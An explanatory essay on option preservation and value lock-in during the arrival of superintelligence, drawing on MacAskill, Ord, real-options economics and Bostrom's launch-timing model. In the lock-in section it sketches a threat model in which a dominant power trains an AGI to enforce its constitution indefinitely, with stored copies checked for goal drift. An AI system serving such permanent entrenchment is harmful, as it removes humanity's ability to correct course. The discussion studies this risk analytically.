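# Does keeping humanity's options open favour patient, longtermist and change-expecting values?

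## What does it mean to keep humanity's options open?

Option preservation is the aim of keeping many different futures reachable and avoiding steps that nobody can undo. Some writers propose it as a guide for the period in which people may build superintelligence, which the moral philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. It appeals partly because it seems that people who disagree about what a good future would contain could all accept leaving the choice for later. The objection is that it favours people who are willing to wait, people who give great weight to the far future, and people who expect values to get better with time.

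A system that powerful needs an aim, or at least a rule about whose instructions it follows. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that whoever builds the system has to decide what it will be loyal to, and that the most obvious arrangement gives the last word to the project's own governing board. If superintelligent labour then comes to make up more than 99 per cent of the economy, whoever controls the system comes close to controlling the world. So at some point one project would determine what happens next, even if all it did was hand power back. MacAskill makes this argument conditional on AI research speeding up very sharply once AI systems do it themselves.

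In a 2018 interview, MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell an AI system to find out what is right and then do it, though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). He would rather have AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create instructive new experiences, while people keep the judgement about right and wrong, or pass it to machines only gradually and over a very long time.

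As instructions to a machine, option preservation means roughly that it should take no irreversible step, stop anyone else from permanently settling the future, and leave the largest decisions to people at a later date. The second instruction requires a good deal of power, which is easy to miss because the policy sounds like restraint. A related but more modest idea is already in use. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, Anthropic writes that humanity need not get everything right but does have to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". For the current phase of development, Anthropic asks the models to put human oversight ahead of their own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without anyone having noticed. This keeps AI systems correctable but does not require anyone to postpone decisions about space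 or the shape of society.

### Lock-in

Option preservation is meant to prevent lock-in, a state in which some values, institutions or holders of power become practically impossible to replace. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill wants to count as a central case a regime that could change course but never does. He prefers a definition from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*, on which a feature of society is locked in at some moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. This definition makes lock-in a matter of degree, since it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable".

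Past rulers could not impose their goals for long, because they died, their successors wanted other things, and the officials they relied on had desires of their own. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, might remove each of these obstacles. In MacAskill's account, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. That power gives the AGI authority over the robots that police and fight. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all, and occasionally reloads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted from their initial goals.

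Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that digital error correction could keep the stored goals intact for millions or even billions of years. An institution worried enough about changing its goals could also forbid any philosophical inquiry that might lead it to do so. They conclude that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military powers could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, leaving open how likely it is, and allow that almost nobody may want to build something they could not later change.

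Lock-in can also happen without a tyrant. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), reports his worry that early space settlement could cause it, because the first settlers' norms and laws could determine who gets to use other celestial bodies long afterwards. If some lock-in is coming anyway, he would prefer that it favour open-minded and exploratory values over narrow ones. But in a passage of the book that appears in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he ranks removing the risk of lock-in altogether above either kind.

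### From the long reflection to viatopia

The best-known proposal of this kind is the long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity debates what is good before taking irreversible decisions. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave it a prominent place in *The Precipice* (2020). He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity would first need to reach existential security, by reducing the risks that could destroy its long-term potential and setting up safeguards to keep them low. People could then take their time deciding how to govern a growing number of planets, how far humans should alter their own bodies, and whether to aim for one unified future or let many different ones unfold. Anyone with other projects could pursue those instead.

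Ord guesses in the book that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on the reflection, while life and progress in most areas continued. He compares this period to the Renaissance. Before each bold step that might be irreversible, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at, but they wouldn't need a finished theory of the good.

MacAskill suggests longer periods. *What We Owe the Future* refers to "many centuries", in an extract that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias. In the 2018 interviews MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion he suggested perhaps a million years. He reasons that civilisation may last for billions of years, so 10,000 years would be like the few minutes a person ought to spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation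 lasted one billion years, 10,000 years would be equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, which is still not long.

The proposal has an awkward feature that its supporters admit. Some options, deliberate extinction being the obvious one, would close off nearly all the others, so anyone who wants to keep options open has a reason to close those. One might then conclude, Ord writes, that "the only thing we should lock in is the minimisation of lock-in". He would soften this by delaying people's ability to choose such options, or by requiring a large supermajority, as many constitutions do for amendments. MacAskill has a name for the same difficulty, the lock-in paradox: some institutions have to stay fixed so that values do not. (Hanson, for one, doubts that anyone could enforce the pause without creating the very power it is supposed to guard against.)

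Viatopia is MacAskill's more general idea of an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before picking a direction. The long reflection is one candidate, with a particular sequence of safety first and then a very long debate. Viatopia is defined only by what the intermediate society has to achieve, so a society that never held one long worldwide debate could in principle qualify, if its institutions were good enough at steering it towards a near-best future.

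Keeping a wide variety of futures possible is one item on what MacAskill calls a provisional list of what viatopia might include. The list also includes people's ability to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability to protect these arrangements. Other items, which he models on John Rawls's primary goods, help a society whatever it wants, such as material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. Option preservation is therefore narrower than viatopia, and someone could accept it while doubting the rest of the list.

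MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two rivals. Utopianism picks an ideal end-state and aims for it. He thinks its record is bad, because people have repeatedly been sure of ideals that their descendants found appalling. Protopianism fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. He objects that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that protopianism gives no way to decide between, for instance, speeding AI up to cure disease and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. He adds that it might even encourage people to take quick wins at the expense of the long term, though people who are ill now may judge that trade-off differently.

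How would any of this work in practice? According to a summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, his model is the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for deciding and left room for experiment in the results. The 2025 essay has more concrete suggestions, though he warns that he has not vetted them deeply:

- Countries could agree to delay large-scale settlement of space and extraction of its resources.
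- New laws and institutions could lapse unless people renew them after, say, 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law naturally expires after 19.
- International projects could begin on explicitly temporary terms. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements; talks on definitive ones began after five years, and those took effect four years later.
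- Governments could try to slow the growth of AI capabilities itself, which would put off many pivotal decisions at once.

The range is wide. A law that lapses after 20 years asks much less of anyone's patience than a debate that lasts 10,000.

### The settlement programme

Suppose that a superintelligent system exists and reliably does what it is told. It has drawn up a programme that includes a constitution for society, which machines would enforce, and rules for settling and dividing up the solar system and the stars beyond. If people start the programme now, it will bring large benefits within a few years, including cures for most diseases, great wealth and abundant energy. But once it is running, nobody can ever replace the constitution or take back the claims to other worlds. The alternative is to delay the programme for, say, fifty years while people deliberate and ordinary life goes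 on.

This invented case makes an important simplification by tying the early benefits to the permanent step. In reality, some of the cures might come without the constitution, and the more the two can be separated, the less there is to disagree about.

### Patience, and who counts

Two people can agree on every fact about the settlement programme and still disagree about whether to start it. One reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Its yearly rate, ρ, is low for patient values and high for impatient ones. If ρ is 2 per cent, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 37 per cent of the same benefit today; if ρ is zero, it counts in full. The preference is called "pure" because it excludes other reasons for wanting things sooner, such as the risk that a promised benefit may never arrive, or that it may go to somebody richer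 who needs it less.

MacAskill begins his argument against discounting for time alone with an example that The Philosopher recounts. If a girl cuts herself on broken glass left on a mountain trail, whoever left it is to blame, whether it happens the next day or in the next century. MacAskill also treats distance in time as morally like distance in space, so people in distant times have much the same claim on us as people in distant lands.

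People also disagree about whose interests count. The person-affecting view, as defined here, counts only the interests of people who already exist, though philosophers also use the name for milder views. The impersonal view also counts the good of people who may or may not come to exist. If a girl is born thirty years after the decision about the settlement programme, the person-affecting view gives her no weight in that decision, while the impersonal view gives her as much weight as anyone else.

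Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the decisive one, in many choices today. MacAskill summarised the case for it to Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we can make a difference to their lives. On the second claim, Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species, and it might last much longer. The third claim is factual, and someone who accepts the other two can still reject it by arguing that the effects of present actions fade out. Lock-in is one answer, because the effects of a decision this century would not fade if it could fix institutions for millions of years.

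Neither patience nor longtermism implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A thirty-year-old man with no pure time preference who holds the person-affecting view would wait until he is eighty for a benefit only slightly larger than the one on offer today. He is perfectly patient, but he gives no weight to the people of the year 3000.

Suppose a woman discounts at 1 per cent a year, holds the impersonal view, and believes that some choice today will affect a million times as many people in a thousand years as it affects now, each to the same extent. A thousand years of discounting at that rate divides the weight of each benefit by about 21,000, so the far future still outweighs the present by nearly 48 to 1. She is a longtermist about that choice despite her impatience. After ten thousand years, though, the divisor is greater than 10 to the power of 43, and hardly any number of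 people could make up for it. Partly for this reason, longtermists usually set the rate at or near zero. Even then, they need not favour waiting. A longtermist who fears that a rival will start a worse permanent programme first may want to start this one today for the sake of the far future.

### The three charges

The objection that option preservation takes sides consists of three charges, and no single text makes all of them.

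1. **Delay.** Holding the settlement programme back postpones its benefits, which costs more by the lights of impatient values than of patient ones.
2. **Who pays.** People alive today bear the cost of caution, and some of them will die before the benefits arrive, while much of the gain goes to people who do not yet exist and whom the person-affecting view does not count.
3. **Expected change of values.** Leaving the largest decisions to later generations suits those who expect better values to emerge, and it works against those who expect value drift, meaning a change in society's values that their own view would regard as loss and not as improvement.

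## When is an open option worth its price, and by whose standards?

Delaying the settlement programme has a downside, but it preserves option value, which is the worth of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, instead of committing now. Since the 1970s, economists have had a theory of when a single decision-maker should accept that trade-off. In that theory, an option is never worth less than nothing, because its owner doesn't have to use it. But when people have different values, an option can be worse than nothing for some of them, because someone else may use it.

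### Irreversible decisions under uncertainty

The theory began when Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that its owner can develop now or leave alone. Development is irreversible, and the future value of the wild land is uncertain but may become clearer with time. The calculation should give preservation some extra value, because an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later, knowing more.

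Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris with public forests in its way. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. This holds even if the planners are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result of a gamble.

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Option value* (2023) retells a standard example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected net value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen raises this to $773, so the firm should pay up to $173 for the right to wait.

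The $173 is, after rounding, the value of learning minus the cost of delay, which Traeger (2013) separates in *What's the Option?*. Applied to the factory, his definitions give learning a value of $227, because the firm avoids a one-in-two chance of building a factory that loses $455. Delaying the project for a year without learning anything would cost $55.

Waiting can be a mistake even when it would bring valuable information. If a widget sold for $400 this year and everything else stayed the same, building now would be worth $800 and the firm should build at once, even though the information would still be worth $227 to a firm that waited. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

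Why can the value of learning never be negative? In Traeger's two-period model the reason is a short inequality:

E[max u(x, θ)] ≥ max E[u(x, θ)]

x is the later choice, θ is what the decision-maker learns in the meantime, u measures how good the outcome is, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The left side is the average result if she learns θ before picking the best x, and the right side is the best average result she can get if she has to pick x without knowing θ. Learning θ first is at least as good, because she can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. The same u appears on both sides, so the inequality assumes that the people who bear the burden of the delay, make the later choice and judge the result all want the same thing.

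The theory also requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis. If fifty years of deliberation taught nobody anything about the machine-enforced constitution, the delay would be pure loss. An open option is worth having only because it leads to a better decision, so it should not be counted as a separate benefit. A society that kept its options open and then chose no better than before would have delayed for nothing.

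In the OECD's forest example, waiting is always better than permanently committing to preserve the forest, as long as farming might turn out to be the better use of the land. So if option value is a reason to delay the settlement programme, it is also a reason not to ban it for ever.

Waiting can be irreversible too. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, a society that cuts emissions early may regret the money it spent, but warming and damage grow if it waits for better science. Deaths from diseases that the settlement programme would have cured are also permanent. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out more generally that reversibility comes in degrees. People can partly undo many supposedly permanent steps, and a chance to act often shrinks or disappears while they wait.

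The original results are also limited to all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits rise in a straight line with the amount invested, as *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains. If people could start a tenth of the settlement programme, or half of it, the prospect of learning more would not necessarily make them start less. Narain and colleagues think that the exceptions are rather special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, identifies one, which arises when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

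There is little evidence on the size of option value. The OECD chapter cites research by Bulte and colleagues on tropical forest in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites Corrigan and colleagues, who surveyed 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake, Iowa. The answers implied that committing now, instead of learning for another year, had a cost equal to more than 75 per cent of what respondents would pay on average for options to improve the water. Neither finding is much evidence about the option value at stake in settling other star systems.

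### Not knowing what one will want

Besides lacking facts, the decision-maker may be unsure what she will want. Koopmans (1962) speculated about this problem in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (published as a chapter in 1964). In a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a decision-maker who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". She might build machinery that can serve many kinds of production, although more specialised machinery would be cheaper if everyone already knew what to produce. Koopmans considered the idea important for long-range planning but hard to formalise, and admitted that his own attempt had not gone very far.

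Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, supplied a formal version. A person first chooses between menus and later picks one item from the menu she has chosen. Kreps assumes that she finds any menu at least as good as a shorter menu made up of some of the same items, and he allows two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. With one further technical condition, she behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes and expected to satisfy whichever taste she turned out to have. In symbols, the value of a menu A is

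V(A) = Σ max u_s(x)

where s runs over her possible future tastes, x over the items on the menu, and u_s(x) is what item x is worth to her if she has taste s, weighted by how likely that taste is. Suppose that a woman booking a restaurant is equally likely to want fish or meat, and that the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other one 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7, a restaurant that serves both is worth 10, and she would pay up to 3 more for the longer menu.

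Kreps assumes that flexibility is good, in the condition about shorter menus, and does not prove it. The theorem describes the sort of person who meets that condition, someone who wants each of her possible later selves to get what it likes. Kraus and Sagi connect the value of flexibility to time consistency, which requires a person's earlier and later rankings to agree about what she should do later, so her earlier self has no objection to her later choices either.

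A smoker who throws away his cigarettes in the morning does not meet Kreps's condition. He prefers the shorter menu because he expects an evening craving that he doesn't want to satisfy. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory to people like him by allowing them to prefer commitment in some contingencies. A menu's value then depends on how the person's earlier self weighs the preferences he might have later. If the smoker gives his evening craving a negative weight, the better a menu serves the craving, the worse it is by his morning standards.

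Someone who welcomes all her future tastes may still predict them badly. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver treat correct anticipation as a further condition, and they also describe people who completely overlook some of their future tastes.

### When other people choose later

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes one kind of precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. He finds this reasoning implicit in American environmental law. The woman booking a restaurant makes the later choice herself, but when a society pays such a premium over several generations, people who are not yet born will choose for everyone.

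The following two-period model is an invented illustration and comes from none of these papers. A decision-maker can start the settlement programme now or leave the decision to later choosers. Waiting costs her b at once. With probability p_g, the later choosers correct a mistake that she would have made, which is a gain of G. With probability p_b, they overturn a choice that was right, which is a loss of D. Otherwise they do what she would have done. Her present values determine what counts as a mistake and how bad it is. She multiplies everything in the second period by a discount factor δ, which is close to 1 if she is patient. She should wait only if

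δ(p_g·G − p_b·D) > b

Let b be 10, and let G and D be 100 each.

| Decision-maker | δ | p_g | p_b | Value of leaving the choice open | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, expects improvement | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 23.75 | Waits |
| Impatient, expects improvement | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 7.50 | Acts |
| Patient, fears drift | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −23.75 | Acts, and would pay to close the option |
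| Impatient, fears drift | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −7.50 | Acts, and would pay a little to close the option |

The two decision-makers who expect improvement agree on every probability. Both expect the later choosers to do 25 units of good on balance, but the impatient one values this at 7.5 today, which is less than what she loses by waiting. She need not be wildly impatient to reach this result. If the wait lasts fifty years, her δ of 0.3 corresponds to a pure time preference of about 2.4 per cent a year, against about 0.1 per cent for the patient person. Waiting stops being worthwhile when δ falls below 0.4, which corresponds to roughly 1.85 per cent a year.

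Charging both of them the same 10 for waiting is generous to the case for delay. Suppose that the only cost is having to wait for a benefit worth 200. The loss is then 200 × (1 − δ), which comes to 10 for the patient person and 140 for the impatient one. (With more than two periods, each of them would also have a best length of time to wait, which depends on how fast the risks of acting fall.)

Waiting would be a bad choice for a patient person who fears drift, even if it required no sacrifice. She would give up as much as 23.75 today to prevent her successors from making the decision. An impatient person with the same fears would give up at most 7.5, because she cares less about what her successors do. Patience makes people care more about the later choice, whichever way they expect it to go, so it does not by itself lead them to keep options open. The most determined supporters of lock-in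 could well be patient people.

People can also disagree about which changes are corrections. Suppose later generations hear better arguments and conclude that the first settlers should have no special claim to other worlds. A woman who favours the first settlers today, but cares most about getting the question right, can count this as correcting her mistake. A man who favours them as an article of faith will count it as a loss. Even if both think the change equally likely, she will count it under p_g and he will count it under p_b.

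In the classical models, an open option is always worth at least zero. The later chooser may still overturn a right choice if new evidence misleads her. But she changes course only when the evidence makes the change look better by standards she shares with her earlier self, so on average her corrections gain at least as much as her errors lose. In the two-period model, this means that p_g·G is never smaller than p_b·D.

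If the later choosers have different values, described by a function v, then someone who judges by u can expect E[u(x_v, θ)], where x_v is the option that maximises v once θ is known. This can easily be less than she would have got by choosing herself without knowing θ. More knowledge may even make her worse off, since well-informed opponents are better at getting what they want.

Writers on human extinction have debated a similar point. Some argue that civilisation should continue because people can always decide later to end it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Winston (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, collects replies to this argument. One commenter thinks it works best for a person keeping her own options open, and the commenter doesn't trust humanity as a whole to choose as they would. They imagine machines that want to turn the universe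 into paperclips, but first hold a long reflection to decide whether the clips should be green or blue.

Winston worries that the worst futures are those in which nobody in charge has the will or ability to stop. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom Winston quotes, think that most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious control, where those choosing later would make worse decisions than people today.

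In the two-period model, this means that corrections are least likely where they matter most. Suppose the patient person who expects improvement still has an average G of 100 and an average p_g of 0.3, but faces two equally likely kinds of future. In one, correcting the mistake is worth only 20, and later choosers do it with probability 0.55. In the other, it is worth 180, and the probability is 0.05. Her expected gain from corrections is now 10, down from the 30 we got by multiplying the two averages. After subtracting 5 for the choices that later choosers might wrongly overturn, and discounting, leaving the decision open is worth 4.75 to her, so she too should act now.

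Lukas Gloor, whom Winston also quotes, accepts this kind of criticism but still thinks option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important, partly because our descendants will know more about the world than we do.

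## How long would each view wait?

In the two-period model, people can only act now or decide later. With more dates to choose from, two people can agree that some delay is worthwhile but disagree by decades about when it should end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the best date for launching superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may be sensible, but the patient could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He takes up this person-affecting view to see where it leads. In the paper's online discussion, he told readers that he would not argue that the view is correct, though it might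 deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" of several views.

In his simplest case, the choice is between launching now and never launching. The average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Even if launching now is better than never launching, waiting a few years may be much better still.

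### The best launch date

Suppose that developers could launch today, but each year of safety work removes a constant fraction of the launch risk. After t years the risk is

P(t) = p0·e^(−rt)

where p0 is the risk today and r is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Bostrom's formula has five other symbols:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, to match an average of 40 remaining years.
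- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent.
- q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after a successful launch.
- ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference.

A successful launch is worth C = q1/(m1 + ρ) to someone alive when it happens. If life afterwards is as good as life now and ρ is zero, C is 1,400 years.

The formula comes from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. At the best date the two are equal:

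q0 + r·P·C = (m0 + ρ)·(1 − P)·C

The left side is the gain, per year of waiting. People enjoy ordinary life in the meantime (q0), and the probability of catastrophe falls by r·P, which is worth r·P·C to them. The right side is the loss. Launching has an expected value of (1 − P)·C, and this shrinks at the rate m0, because some people die before the launch, and at the rate ρ, because of impatience. As the launch risk falls, the gain from further waiting falls and the loss rises, so there is a single point at which waiting stops being worthwhile. Solving for P gives the launch risk at that point, which Bostrom calls p*:

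p* = [(m0 + ρ) − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r)

The wait is however long it takes for the risk to fall from p0 to p*:

t* = (1/r)·ln(p0/p*)

If p0 is already below p*, people should launch at once.

In one example, the launch risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year, with no time preference and no change in the quality of life. At first, each year of waiting adds about 75 years of expected life and loses 17.5, so waiting is worthwhile. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent and the gain and loss are both about 28.5 years per year of waiting. Launching then would give the average person an expected 910 years of life or so, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

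This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would give a wait of 19.5 years, because people would have less reason to hurry. Bostrom also considers people who value additional years less the more years they already have. He points out that few of us would accept a coin toss that either doubled our remaining life or ended it. If life becomes twice as good and ρ is 3 per cent, accounting for this diminishing value lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

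The model also averages over everyone alive, although the old and ill have less time to wait than the young and healthy. In the model, launch is a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone. Bostrom admits this is a simplification, since people might deploy superintelligence gradually.

### When impatience lengthens the wait

It seems obvious that impatient people would want to launch sooner. In Bostrom's model this depends on what they expect to get.

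Suppose again that a successful launch makes life longer but no better. To someone with no time preference, the 1,400 years that she could win are worth 35 times the 40 years that she could lose. If her ρ is 3 per cent, most of those 1,400 years are too far away to matter much. She values them at about 33 years of life today and her present expectation of 40 at about 18, so the prize is worth less than twice what she is staking. This makes her more cautious. She holds out until the launch risk is down to 15.1 per cent, which takes 11.3 years instead of 9.4. (If her only choice were to launch now or never, the highest risk she would accept would fall from 97 to 44 per cent.)

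Suppose that life after the launch is ten times as good. Much of the benefit then arrives immediately, and each year of waiting forgoes a year of it. Someone with a ρ of 3 per cent accepts a launch risk of 32.4 per cent and waits 4.1 years. Someone with no time preference waits almost as long as before, 9.1 years instead of 9.4, because she already considered 1,400 years of ordinary life well worth waiting for.

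Bostrom notices that impatience can work in either direction, but he doesn't say how much better life has to become before its effect reverses. His formula gives the answer. Differentiating p* with respect to ρ shows whether a little more impatience raises or lowers the acceptable risk. After some cancelling, the derivative has the same sign as

r − (q0/q1)(m0 − m1 + r)

This is zero when

q1/q0 = 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

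With the numbers used here, the switching point is 1 + 0.0243/0.1054, or about 1.23. At that point, life after launch is about 23 per cent better than life now, and everyone waits 9.3 years, whatever their time preference. Impatient people wait longer than patient ones if the improvement is smaller, and less time if it is larger. The switching point rises to about 3.4 if safety work cuts launch risk by only 1 per cent a year, and drops to about 1.04 if it halves the risk every year.

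So delay is worse for impatient people than for patient people only if the settlement programme would make life sufficiently better. The improvement needed is 23 per cent, which seems small compared with everything the programme is supposed to bring, so impatient people probably do have a complaint. If the programme offered only a very long life of the usual quality, they would want more delay than patient people would.

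A better life after launch also shortens the wait only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely better, someone with a ρ of 3 per cent would wait 3.6 years before accepting the gamble, because a catastrophe would deprive her of that life too.

This last point applies less clearly to the settlement programme. In Bostrom's model a failed launch kills everyone, so people alive today have a strong personal reason to wait until launching is safer. In the settlement programme the danger is a bad constitution, under which people would still get their cures. Anyone who cares only about people alive today would therefore have less to fear from starting early and might not want to wait even nine years.

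### When future people count

One reader in the online discussion objected that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Under the model, a now-or-never launch is justified only if it has at least a 3 per cent chance of success. But on these assumptions, a generation with a 5 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years should have taken the gamble, and the loss of everyone born since would not have counted against it.

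If those later people do count, delay at first looks far worse. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed about 10 trillion stars, with 10 billion people around each. On those figures, each second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If the civilisation used the stars' energy to run simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

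Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should try to make technology as safe as possible, rather than advance it as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, therefore matters far more than delay. He reckons that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, 1 per cent of its value is equal to the value of 10 million years.

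The 2003 paper also compares this with a slightly milder version of the person-affecting view, which includes people who will exist whatever we do. On that view, people alive today must survive to benefit, so humanity's survival alone isn't enough. Bostrom wrote that someone who holds this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. His 2026 formula quantifies this trade-off.

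If lost time matters so little, why should a longtermist ever launch? The reason is that humanity might die out while it waits, in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, for instance, that superintelligence could have prevented. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this problem by Binder (2021). Humanity faces a background hazard h, which is the yearly probability of extinction from other causes. A successful launch removes that hazard, while a failed one destroys humanity. If the future after a successful launch is so vast that nothing before it matters by comparison, the best date is the one that maximises the probability of getting there:

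e^(−ht)·(1 − p0·e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. They balance when r·P = h·(1 − P), which gives

p* = h/(h + r)

Bostrom's formula becomes this one if h replaces m0, ρ is zero and the future is so good that the other terms disappear.

For illustration, let h be 0.1 per cent a year, or about a 10 per cent chance of extinction per century. If the launch risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the longtermist waits about 38 years, until the risk is below 1 per cent.

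She and the person who would wait 9.4 years both have a ρ of zero, so she isn't more patient than he is. The 28-year gap between them comes entirely from whom they count. He counts only people who already exist, and 2.5 per cent of them die every year. She regrets those deaths too, but they don't reduce the far larger value she sees in the future, and the yearly risk to that value is only 0.1 per cent.

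Each of them would lose a lot by their own standards if the other's date were chosen. After 38 years of waiting, about 61 per cent of the people alive at the start would have died, if the death rate stayed constant. The average person's expected remaining life would be about 565 years, less than the 700 years from launching immediately at a 50 per cent risk. Launching after 9.4 years would give humanity an 81 per cent chance of reaching the vast future, compared with 95 per cent after 38 years, and that difference of 14 percentage points is an enormous loss for someone who thinks nearly everything of value lies in that future.

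Each of them would lose somewhat less in a compromise than you might expect from these figures. After a 20-year wait, the average person alive today could still expect about 813 years of life, and humanity's chance would be 92 per cent.

### How much depends on the speed of safety work

The table shows how long each view would wait if launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 0.1, 1, 10 or 50 per cent a year. Most of the waits for existing people come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The row for ρ = 0 and a life ten times better is calculated from Bostrom's formula, and the last two rows are calculated from Binder's model with h at 0.1 per cent. The final row adds impatience to Binder's model by replacing h with h + ρ. The accepted launch risk assumes safety progress of 10 per cent a year.

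| Whose good counts | After a successful launch | ρ | Accepted launch risk | Wait at 0.1% | Wait at 1% | Wait at 10% | Wait at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | Longer life, equally good | 0 | 18.6% | None | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Existing people | Longer life, equally good | 3% | 15.1% | 142 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Existing people | Longer life, ten times better | 0 | 19.1% | None | None | 9.1 years | 3.8 years |
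| Existing people | Longer life, ten times better | 3% | 32.4% | None | None | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Future people too | Vast future | 0 | 0.9% | 3 months | 170 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |
| Future people too | Vast future | 3% | 22.7% | None | None | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |

An impatient longtermist would launch earlier than a patient person who cares only about people alive today. Time preference changes the wait by two to five years on the person-affecting view in the 10 per cent column, but by 30 years on the impersonal view.

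The speed of safety work matters even more. Bostrom observes that people should launch early both when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people go on dying. The longtermist who would wait 170 years if progress were 1 per cent a year would also launch early, within three months, if it were only 0.1 per cent, because safety work would then remove risk hardly any faster than other dangers add it.

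The views also differ less on how long to wait when launch risk falls faster. If the risk halves every year, the patient longtermist and the patient person who counts only existing people would wait for times that differ by four and a half years. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, the difference is less than a year and a half.

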